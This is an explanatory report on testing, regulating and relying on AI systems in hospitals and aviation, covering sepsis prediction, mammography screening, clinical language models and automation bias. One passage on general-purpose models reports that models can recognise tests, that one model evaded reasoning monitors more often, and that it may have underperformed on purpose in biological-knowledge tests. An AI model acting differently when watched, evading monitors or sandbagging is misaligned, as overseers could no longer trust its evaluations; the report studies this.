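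Held-out cases usually come from the same hospitals and years as the training cases and share any mistake in how the developers labelled them, so testing on them can overstate a system's accuracy. The best-known example is the sepsis model from Epic Systems, which sells hospitals their record software. Hundreds of American hospitals had switched the model on. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 hospital stays and got 0.63.

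Most of the gap came from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. Wong and colleagues add that antibiotics were among the model's inputs. The model could therefore be credited with predicting sepsis that a doctor had already spotted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to Medicare's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had stepped in. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

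In the Michigan test, 2,552 patients had sepsis. The model raised an alert for 6,971 patients, of whom 843 (about 12%) had sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 cases, or two-thirds of the total. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom the doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time. This is the most useful figure for a hospital, because an alert adds nothing when the staff already know the patient has sepsis.

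Testers can check bail scores only on defendants whom judges thought safe enough to release, because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Better labels would not fill this gap in the test data, which excludes the people for whom the score might have made the most difference.

### Testing at other hospitals

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its model that each hospital could fine-tune, or adjust to its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested this version at four American health systems, on 227,091 visits after the hospitals had begun to use it. For each system, they found the score at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, then counted how many of the resulting alerts were right.

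| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits in which the patient had sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis (PPV) | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version of the sepsis model did better than the old one at every site. But a threshold that suits one hospital can be badly wrong for another. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases, and Emory would have had many more false alarms with Michigan's cut-off of 14. The model did best where patients arrived with sepsis already developing and worst at the two large referral centres, where sepsis more often begins on the ward in people who are already very ill. Each site fine-tuned the model first, so the figures do not cover hospitals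 that install it without doing so.

The 60% excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis in the first hour, before their blood count had come back, because Epic advises against trusting the score in that case. At Michigan this removed 30% of the sepsis cases, and catching 60% of the remaining 70% means catching 42% of all cases. There may be little left to predict when a patient arrives with full-blown sepsis, but a doctor in the emergency department should know that the lack of an alert in that first hour is no evidence against sepsis.

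The result also depends on how the testers count. The figures in the table treat a whole visit as one case, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and nurses see the scores one at a time. When the researchers judged each score separately, asking whether the patient would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours, staff had to look at between 21 and 35 alerts to find one true case. Emory's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.76 when calculated score by score over the whole stay. Counting by visit suits a hospital deciding whom to put on a watchlist, while counting by score suits one deciding whether to interrupt a nurse.

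The older model's performance had also varied outside Michigan. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests, so at the worst site the model ranked patients slightly worse than chance.

### Trials of the system in use

An accurate alert may still not help a patient, because staff may ignore it or have nothing better to offer than the care they were already giving. To find out whether a system helps, researchers have to compare care with and without it. The largest trial to do this so far is MASAI, which tested AI in a Swedish breast screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results.

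Between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening. In ordinary screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other kind, software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The main measure was *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening missed and that came to light before the next round or within two years of the last one. Counting the cancers found in each group would not have been enough, because a more sensitive method may find tumours that would never have caused trouble. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided beforehand to call AI-supported screening no worse, or "non-inferior", if they could rule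 out a rate more than 20% higher. The result narrowly met that standard, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers, although a reduction is the most likely interpretation of the results.

The gain in detection is firmer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports the trial's earlier results, in which screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, while the radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Once interval cancers are included, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI (6.4 of about 7.95 cancers per 1,000 women) and roughly 74% without it (5.0 of about 6.76). Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so screening with AI found more cancers without a higher rate of false alarms. The improvement held for invasive cancers but not for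 those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules, which is some reassurance that the software wasn't merely finding harmless ones.

MASAI tested a particular arrangement of software and radiologists, so its result applies to that arrangement as a whole. A clinic where only one radiologist reads each scan has no second reading to eliminate, so it can't assume that adding the same software would produce the same gain.

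### Language models in the clinic

The fullest evidence on language models in ordinary care comes from Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi and built a tool called AI Consult into its record system. As the clinician writes up a visit, a language model reads the notes and shows a green, yellow or red signal according to how serious a problem it finds. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of about 40,000 visits, in which clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, which makes the model, so a randomised trial was the natural next step.

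*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) describes that trial, which covered about 10,500 visits to 16 Penda clinics. The researchers randomly gave some clinical officers, who are trained clinicians but not doctors, access to the tool. They then telephoned patients to find out whether treatment had failed within 14 days, for instance because symptoms had persisted or the clinician had missed a diagnosis. They designed the trial to detect a halving of such failures, from 2% to 1%. Failure rates were similar with and without the tool. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

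The tool did improve the clinicians' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans, as judged by an expert panel, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient. Better plans may lead to better health only slowly, or most people who visit a primary care clinic may recover whatever anyone does. Penda also audits its clinicians regularly, which left less to improve than there would be in a poorer clinic. These explanations are all plausible, and the trial doesn't show which are correct. It also doesn't show that the advice is harmless. The panel reviewed 1,000 visits and rated the advice at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 42 of them.

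Two other randomised trials gave a language model a narrower job. O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026), in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, tested one as an aid in treating complex heart patients. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. A narrow job makes it easier to decide what to measure. The Kenyan researchers, whose tool may comment on anything from malaria to malnutrition, admit that they do not know what the best outcome to measure would be.

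### Failures too rare to see

In the Kenyan trial, 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the other group died or were hospitalised. The researchers' calculations suggested that detecting a modest difference in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients. The problem is harder still for testers who hope to see no failures at all.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers who have seen no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* so high that a clean run would happen less than 5% of the time. The boundary is where

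(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is very close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So the upper bound on the failure rate is

p ≈ 3/n

By the statisticians' rule of three, if a system has had no failures in testing, the upper limit on its true failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about three divided by the number of trials. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, by Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, reports a physician review of 1,469 records from a language-model tool in Kenyan clinics. If physicians found no example of a particular dangerous mistake in a review of that size, the mistake could still occur about once in every 490 visits, which would mean several times a week in a busy network of clinics.

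To show in this way that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, testers would have to fly 3 billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years. One failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, and if the engineers changed the software to fix the fault, they would have to start again.

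The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Three hundred hours of trials in clear weather put no upper bound on the failure rate in fog. Simulators can supply millions of hours cheaply, but the quality of that evidence depends on how closely the simulator matches real conditions.

### What aviation does instead

Since nobody can fly the 3 billion hours, regulators look at how engineers built the system as well as how it performed, an approach called *development assurance*. Engineers write down what each part must do, trace every requirement to the code that carries it out, and test the code against it. The more serious a failure would be, the more checks are required, and the more of them must be done by people who did not write the code. For software whose failure could destroy an aircraft, engineers must show that their tests exercise each condition that can change a decision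 in the program.

Regulators also rely on redundancy. If two systems do the same job, each fails once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are unrelated, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Testing can establish each system's failure rate, because that takes only 300,000 failure-free hours, which a hundred aircraft could fly in about four months. The combined rate depends on the failures being unrelated, which test flights can't prove. Engineers have to argue for that from the design, by giving the two systems different sensors, power supplies and sometimes programmers. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs would be a poor choice, because they would probably make similar mistakes.

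The third protection is a stated operational domain. If the designers certify a camera system for daylight and good visibility, the crew must not rely on it at night. Stating the domain limits what the tests have to cover and gives the pilot a plain rule for when to stop relying on the system.

Traditional assurance is hard to apply to machine learning. A reviewer can ask which requirement a line of code serves, but nobody writes the millions of numbers inside a neural network, and no single one corresponds to a requirement. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency points out that a machine-learning system's behaviour depends heavily on the data it learned from (EASA (2026)). The agency proposes *learning assurance*, which applies the discipline of traditional assurance to the data and the training.

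Engineers usually draw the traditional process as a V. They go down the left side from the requirements for the whole aircraft to the smallest piece of code, and up the right side testing each piece, then the whole, against those requirements. Cima and colleagues, who include staff of EASA and of Daedalean, a Swiss maker of flight software, describe a W-shaped version with a second V in the middle for the learning. Their example is a network that finds other aircraft in pictures from a camera. The steps run as follows:

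1. The engineers set the requirements, such as how far away the system must detect a small aircraft and in what light.
2. They collect and label pictures that match those requirements, and divide them into sets for training, for tuning and for the final test.
3. They decide how to measure success, which kinds of network to try and how to choose among them, before any training begins.
4. They train the networks and pick the best.
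5. They run the chosen network on the test pictures, to estimate how it will do on new ones and to see where it fails.
6. They convert it to run on the aircraft's own computer, which usually differs from the one they trained it on.
7. They check the converted network again, since the conversion can change its answers, and measure how fast it runs and how much memory it takes.
8. They go back and check independently that the data were complete and representative and that nobody misused them, for example by letting test pictures slip into the training set.
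9. They test the finished system against the requirements they started with.

Step 8 would have caught the trouble with the Epic model's labels if someone outside the development team had asked what each label meant. But the W-shaped process doesn't bring a network anywhere near one failure in a billion hours. A network may miss an aircraft in a noticeable share of pictures, and checking ten in a row helps less than one might expect because consecutive pictures look alike. Cima and colleagues therefore combine the network with conventional tracking software and a monitor that detects when the camera's pictures are unlike anything in the training data. A separate dispute is whether thorough testing can make up for not understanding how a network reaches its answers.

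### EASA's levels and its proposed rules

EASA divides AI in aviation into levels according to how much is left to the user. Level 0 software collects and analyses information with no link to a decision. Level 1 software assists a person who decides, as a sepsis score does in a hospital. A Level 2 system makes some decisions or takes some actions itself while a person supervises, and a Level 3 system runs with little or no human intervention in real time.

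EASA also wants the effort spent on assurance to match both the safety risk and "the degree of reliance placed on the AI-based system". A tool may need no approval if people fully and independently verify everything it produces, but if they rely on its output in safety-related work without checking it, it should go through an approval strict enough for the risk. So the same program for reading maintenance records could need no approval at an airline where an engineer rechecks each record, and a strict approval at an airline where nobody does.

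The principle is sensible, and hospitals could adopt it now. Its weakness is that it relies on people to "verify" the tool's work. An engineer who has found no mistakes in a year may begin to skim, and so rely on the tool more than anyone approved. EASA acknowledges that simply putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, but a regulator who visits once can't easily tell whether the engineer checked the work carefully or just signed it off.

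Most of this framework is still guidance. In November 2025, EASA proposed rules, NPA 2025-07, that set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA's notice, the proposal responds to the EU's AI Act and covers the areas of aviation that the Act names, with other areas to follow. EASA still described it as a proposal in September 2026. A separate guidance document, which covers Level 3 and systems that learn by trial and error for the first time, was open for comment until 12 August 2026 (EASA, 2026).

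No machine-learning system seems to have been approved yet to advise airline pilots on flying the aircraft. The leading candidate has been PilotEye, which Daedalean developed with the American equipment maker Avidyne. It uses cameras and a neural network to spot nearby aircraft, including those with their transponders off, which the collision avoidance system cannot detect. Cima and colleagues described Daedalean's system as "on a path to certification". EASA's September 2026 paper lists assistance to aircrew among the uses the industry is exploring and mentions no certified example. The paper might omit an American approval for small private aircraft, but it would very probably mention a European one.

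### After approval

A system can get worse without anyone changing it, which engineers call *drift*. The patients may change, as when a community hospital becomes a referral centre and takes in sicker people. Wong and colleagues give the Epic model's AUROC as 0.92 at MetroHealth and 0.82 at Michigan, so the model could become less accurate at such a hospital. Medical practice may also change. The first Epic model used antibiotics to make its predictions, so if doctors start giving them earlier, the same patient gets a different score.

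The system can also influence the clinical decisions that testers use to judge it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a laboratory culture and given antibiotics. In a doubtful case, an alert may prompt a doctor to do both, and the case is then recorded as sepsis and the alert as correct. The researchers thought this might have made the new model look more accurate than it was, but the hospitals' sepsis rates had not risen after the switch, so a large effect is unlikely. Conversely, if a doctor acts on an alert so early that the patient never becomes seriously ill, the record will show a false alarm.

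One remedy is to run a system silently, so that it scores patients but nobody sees the scores. Wong and colleagues wanted to test both Epic models this way at once, but the hospitals needed one of them switched on.

Monitoring reveals some problems much sooner than others. Suppose a hospital gets 300 alerts a month, of which 60 are normally correct. Chance typically moves that number by about seven in either direction, so a fall to 36 would stand out immediately. Missed cases are harder to count because there is no alert to follow up, and the hospital has to search the records of patients the system didn't flag. If a harm occurs once in several thousand patients, a single hospital may need years to see a pattern.

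Somebody must then act on the result. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan researchers published their findings, Epic counted more than 100 organisations still using its original sepsis model and 95, with 731 hospitals, using the new one.

Updates need their own tests, even when they improve the system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of the software, the older of which was used in the Swedish trial, MASAI. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. For interval cancers the shares were about the same, at 44.5% and 45.0%. In the trial, a second radiologist read the scans that scored 10, so an update that changes which scans score 10 also changes which women get a second reader. The newer version is probably better, but the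 trial tested only the older one, and a hospital that applies the trial's results to the newer version has to assume that the rest of the arrangement works as before.

### Models that answer any question

A general-purpose language model makes each of these steps harder because it has no single task from which testers could draw a representative set of cases. A model can pass a medical examination by answering clear questions with one right answer, but a doctor on a ward may type only half a history and leave out an allergy. The Kenyan developers dealt with this partly by narrowing the model's task. They gave it fixed instructions, written definitions of a serious problem, and a required format for its replies. A tool with one task in one setting can go through the same tests as a sepsis score.

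Developers also update models faster than researchers can test them in trials. The Kenyan trial used a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The Kenyan researchers ask readers to treat their result as a benchmark for its time, and they expect newer models to do better. Newer models very likely do better on average, but they may make different mistakes from the ones a doctor has learned to watch for. A clinic that wants to keep its evidence up to date needs to save a set of its own past cases and test each new version on them before switching.

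Testing is also difficult because some models seem to recognise when they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass every test it could detect. In 2025, Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 commented on being tested in about 13% of transcripts from one automated assessment, mostly when the scenario was strange, according to Fortune (2025). Anthropic still considered the model safe, but called the finding an "urgent sign that our evaluation scenarios need to be made more realistic".

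Counting such remarks does not measure the problem well. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being under evaluation in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo warned that Sol may have recognised fewer tests or may have revealed less often that it recognised them. OpenAI wrote in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports its tests of the model, that Astra showed more signs of awareness of being tested than its predecessor and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, quotes both statements in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Based on uneven results in some tests of dangerous biological knowledge, he suspects that the model held back in them, though the unevenness could have more ordinary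 explanations.

A model's ability to tell a test from real work matters less for a doctor asking about a drug dose than for AI agents that order tests or change records. The evidence mainly concerns how models behave when they have a chance to misbehave, and there is little reason to think that a model would give the right dose in an examination but withhold it on a ward. With agents, the concern is what they do when nobody seems to be watching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". By the rule of three, a test run without failures limits the failure rate only in conditions like those of the test, and if a model can tell the test from real work, the conditions differ in some way. Hospitals can reduce the difference by testing an agent on real records in its normal surroundings, with its actions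 held back until a person has reviewed them.

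## Why experts follow wrong advice and reject right advice

Reviewing an AI agent's proposed actions protects patients only if the reviewer can tell good proposals from bad ones. Doctors, pilots and judges who receive AI advice face the same task, because even a well-tested system is sometimes wrong. Experiments since the 1990s show that people do this badly. They accept advice that contradicts the evidence in front of them and reject advice that would have corrected their own mistakes.

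### Two rates of reliance

To find out whether advice changed a decision, researchers need to know what the person would have decided without it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask people for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and then ask again. They set aside the cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because there nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. From the disagreements they calculate two rates:

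- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong at first switches to the AI's correct advice.
- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who was right at first keeps her answer when the AI's advice is wrong.

Suppose a doctor judges whether each of 100 patients has sepsis, first on her own and then after seeing an AI system's advice. Her first judgment is right for 70 patients, and the AI is right for 80.

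| Doctor's first answer | AI's advice | Patients | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 | 58 |
| Wrong | Right | 22 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 77 |

Her relative AI reliance is 11 out of 22, or 50%, and her relative self-reliance is 8 out of 12, or 67%. The advice raised the number of patients she is right about from 70 to 77, but she would have been right about 80 if she had copied the AI every time.

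An older measure of over-reliance counts how often the final answer agrees with wrong advice, whatever the person thought at first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used this measure and ten that used Schemmer's. By the older measure, the doctor over-relies on the AI for 12 of the 20 patients about whom it is wrong. But in eight of those cases she would have made the same mistake without advice, so the AI misled her in only four. Teaching her to resist the AI might help with those four, but the other eight need better diagnosis.

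Schemmer's rates leave out those eight patients, which is a weakness because a doctor who finds that the AI agrees with her may stop looking for other explanations. Two of the reviewed experiments used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues that classifies all the combinations of first answer, advice and final answer, including those where the AI supports a doctor's wrong first answer. Measuring the first answer also changes the situation, because it makes people think about a case before they see the advice, and a busy doctor may not do that.

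Schemmer and colleagues tested their measure on 199 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI's advice would be right exactly half the time. Among the 100 people who got advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. These people therefore gave up a right answer for wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they gave up a wrong answer for right advice. This suggests they could not easily tell the two apart, although Schemmer and colleagues concluded that they could recognise wrong advice to a high degree. They mostly stuck to their first answer, whatever the AI advised, and their accuracy was 55.5% before the advice and 53.9% after it.

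### Reported trust and actual reliance

Many studies ask people how much they trust a system. Schemmer and colleagues did too, with statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", but they distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A person may rely on an adviser she doesn't trust, like the slapdash tax adviser, or reject a particular suggestion from an adviser she generally trusts.

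A trust score rates a whole system with one number, whereas people decide whether to rely on the system case by case. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so what they said accounted for about 18% of the variation in what they did. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may also report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them. If a hospital's doctors rate their sepsis software highly, the software may be good, or it may make the same mistakes as the doctors.

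### Following too often or in the wrong cases

The doctor in the table did worse than the AI alone. She might have followed it too rarely or for the wrong patients. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) separates these two faults by comparing a person with an ideal reasoner who has the same information.

They define the *reliance level* as the share of disagreements in which the person sides with the AI. The doctor disagreed with the AI about 34 patients and ended up on its side for 15 of them (11 when it was right and 4 when it was wrong), so her reliance level is 44%. Now suppose that 20 of the 34 are ordinary patients, and the AI is right about 18 of them. The other 14 have had organ transplants, and the doctor is right about 10 of those. Guo and colleagues would calculate four scores:

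1. The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it, which here is 80 patients right.
2. The benchmark is the ideal reasoner's score. She follows the AI for the 20 ordinary patients and her own judgement for the 14 transplant patients, which gives 18 + 10 right answers. With the 58 patients on whom everyone was right from the start, she reaches 86.
3. A third score is for an ideal reasoner who may side with the AI only 15 times, as the doctor did. She uses all 15 on ordinary patients and is right about 82 in all, on average.
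4. The doctor's actual score is 77.

The doctor falls nine patients short of the benchmark. Four of these (86 − 82) are due to following the AI too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call *reliance loss*. The other five (82 − 77) are due to following it for the wrong patients, which they call *discrimination loss*. They then divide both losses by the most that human judgement could add to the AI, which is 86 − 80 = 6. This gives a reliance loss of 0.67 and a discrimination loss of 0.83. A doctor who follows the AI too rarely needs to learn how good it is overall, whereas one who follows it for the wrong patients needs to learn where it fails.

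Guo and colleagues reanalysed three earlier experiments and revised the usual account of over-reliance. In one, people answered questions from the American law school admission test with an AI's help, and the original researchers suspected that explanations had led them to rely on the AI too much. People did follow it too often, but nearly all the loss in their performance came from following it on the wrong questions. In another, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reasoner would have gained almost nothing from their opinions, so the experiment could hardly have shown a person improving on the AI. In the third, members of the public predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and they did better when they gave a probability than when they answered yes or no.

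The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different, because an ideal reasoner fitted to past data appears to make better decisions than anyone could have made at the time. Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate, but the exact size of the losses is uncertain.

### Automation bias in the cockpit

Psychologists first studied these problems in aviation. In the 1990s Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues gave the name *automation bias* to people's tendency to rely on a machine's prompts instead of checking the situation themselves. They described two kinds of mistake. In an *error of commission*, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it. In an *error of omission*, a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it.

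*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment on 80 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. They pressed buttons when the gauges went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions. The researchers told them that the aid was sometimes wrong but that the gauges and map never were. Out of 100 events, the aid did not announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

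Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although the correct information was on the same screen. Only one student resisted all six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter followed every one.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with about 84 for those without it. A system can therefore cause automation bias and still do more good than harm. Whether it does depends on how serious the new mistakes are compared with the ones it prevents. An aid that helps people respond correctly to five more events in 100 may still do more harm than good if it makes them miss a fire.

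On average, the students guessed that the aid gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. They still followed it when it was wrong, so knowing that a system makes mistakes was not enough to make them check it.

In the next experiment, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs as pilot and co-pilot. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and the pairs did no better than the students working alone. This is a concern for hospitals that count on a colleague to catch what both the doctor and the software have missed.

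Pilots made mistakes similar to those of the students who pressed buttons for course credit. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the crew alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire that they could check. Virtually all the pilots shut down the engine. One could defend this choice because a fire is much worse than a needless shutdown, but the pilots themselves answered afterwards that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running.

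The researchers also tested whether pilots make fewer such mistakes when they have to answer for their decisions. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) found that students and pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But in the pilot experiment they later published in *Automation Bias*, telling pilots that they would be accountable made no significant difference. Careful people may simply feel more accountable than others, in which case telling people they are accountable will not make them more careful.

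### The collision at Überlingen

Unlike Skitka's students, who obeyed a machine that was wrong, the Tupolev crew in the 2002 collision near Überlingen disobeyed a correct instruction from a machine. Late that evening, a single controller in Zurich was handling the whole area, and an unexpected arrival at another airport kept drawing him to a second screen ten feet away. The display that would have warned him of a conflict was off for maintenance. The telephones were not working either, so a controller in Germany who saw the danger tried to call him three times but could not get through.

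The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the times of events in the last minute, which investigators reconstructed from the recorders. Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller noticed the conflict and told the Tupolev to descend quickly. Seven seconds later, the collision avoidance systems told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew descended. In the Tupolev, the copilot, who had no assigned duties on that flight, objected that the system was telling them to climb, and the commander answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his instruction and added that the other aircraft was at two o'clock, to their right, when it was approaching from their left. Five seconds before the impact, the copilot said again, "It says 'climb'."

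By the definitions used earlier, this is under-reliance, because the crew rejected correct advice. They did so because they had two contradictory sources of advice and their manual ranked one above the other, not because of a vague distrust of machines. The manual described the controller's instructions as the most important tool and the collision avoidance system as an additional instrument. The manufacturer's guide called the system a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could easily take to mean that the controller came first. The Boeing's operator used clearer American guidance. The investigators concluded that both crews had followed their own procedures, and that the difference between the procedures led to the collision.

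No crew could have worked out in 36 seconds which adviser to believe, so the German investigators proposed a rule. According to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, they asked the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets aviation standards, to require pilots to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller instructs and never to manoeuvre against it. The investigators argued that the only response the system allows is to follow the advisory. The two units coordinate their advisories, so if one crew does the opposite of what its unit advises, it becomes dangerous for the other crew to comply. Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a page by a pilot, confirms that ICAO now agrees, and European law has the same rule.

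The rule works because pilots don't have to use any judgement, and it is acceptable because an unnecessary climb does so little harm. But a hospital that ordered doctors to obey every sepsis alert would give antibiotics to many people who did not need them, and a court that bound judges to a risk score would jail people based on an average.

### Doctors who see wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious a scan looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

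| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong advice harmed the least experienced radiologists most, but it also cut the accuracy of the most experienced by almost half. With correct advice, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a department that assessed its staff only when the software was right would not notice who depended on it. The danger in ordinary practice is probably smaller than the experiment suggests. A clinic would soon stop using software that misgraded 30% of scans, and the radiologists had come to expect good suggestions because the first ten were correct. Since every mammogram came with a suggestion, we cannot tell how many of the 12 scans the radiologists would have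 misgraded without help.

Language models have since produced a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues report a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI and so were presumably better prepared than most. The doctors worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who received unaltered advice. Adjusted for differences between doctors and cases, the gap was 14 percentage points.

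Better models and a quarter of a century of experience with computers do not seem to have made people much better at catching wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice that draws on more than one kind of data, participants who got advice without explanations overrode it in 40% of the cases in which it was wrong. Skitka's students had resisted about 35% of the wrong instructions, though the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

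### When the expert makes the AI worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was 0.23 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. A standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average.

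The average combines gains and losses. Where people alone did better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI alone did better, adding a person reduced performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI. Combinations also tended to lose on tasks that required a decision and to gain on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

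The table of 100 patients shows why a good doctor can drag down a good system. She improves on the AI only by rescuing patients about whom it is wrong and she is right. She makes it worse whenever she rejects its correct advice. She rescued 8 and rejected 11, so she finished 3 below the AI's 80. In general, a person adds to the AI's accuracy only if

relative self-reliance × (cases where only the person is right) > (1 − relative AI reliance) × (cases where only the AI is right)

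Now suppose the hospital buys a better system that is right about 95 patients, while the doctor on her own is still right about 70. A more accurate system leaves her fewer mistakes to catch and more correct advice that she could reject. She might be right and the AI wrong about 3 patients, and the AI right and she wrong about 28. If her habits don't change, she corrects the AI on 2 of the 3 and rejects its correct advice on 14 of the 28. She is now right about 83 patients, which is 6 more than before but 12 fewer than the AI alone. Even if she corrected the AI on all 3, she would be right less often than the AI if she rejected its correct advice more than three times.

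The early trials of language models fit this pattern. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult written cases, and half of them could use GPT-4, then a leading model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model working alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. In 2025 the same group reported a trial in which 92 doctors made decisions about treatment and care. The model raised their scores by 6.5 points, and the doctors who used it did about as well as the model alone. So doctors can benefit from a language model, but their own knowledge did not measurably improve on the model's performance in either trial. Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, so it is now harder for a doctor to add anything on written cases, by the arithmetic above.

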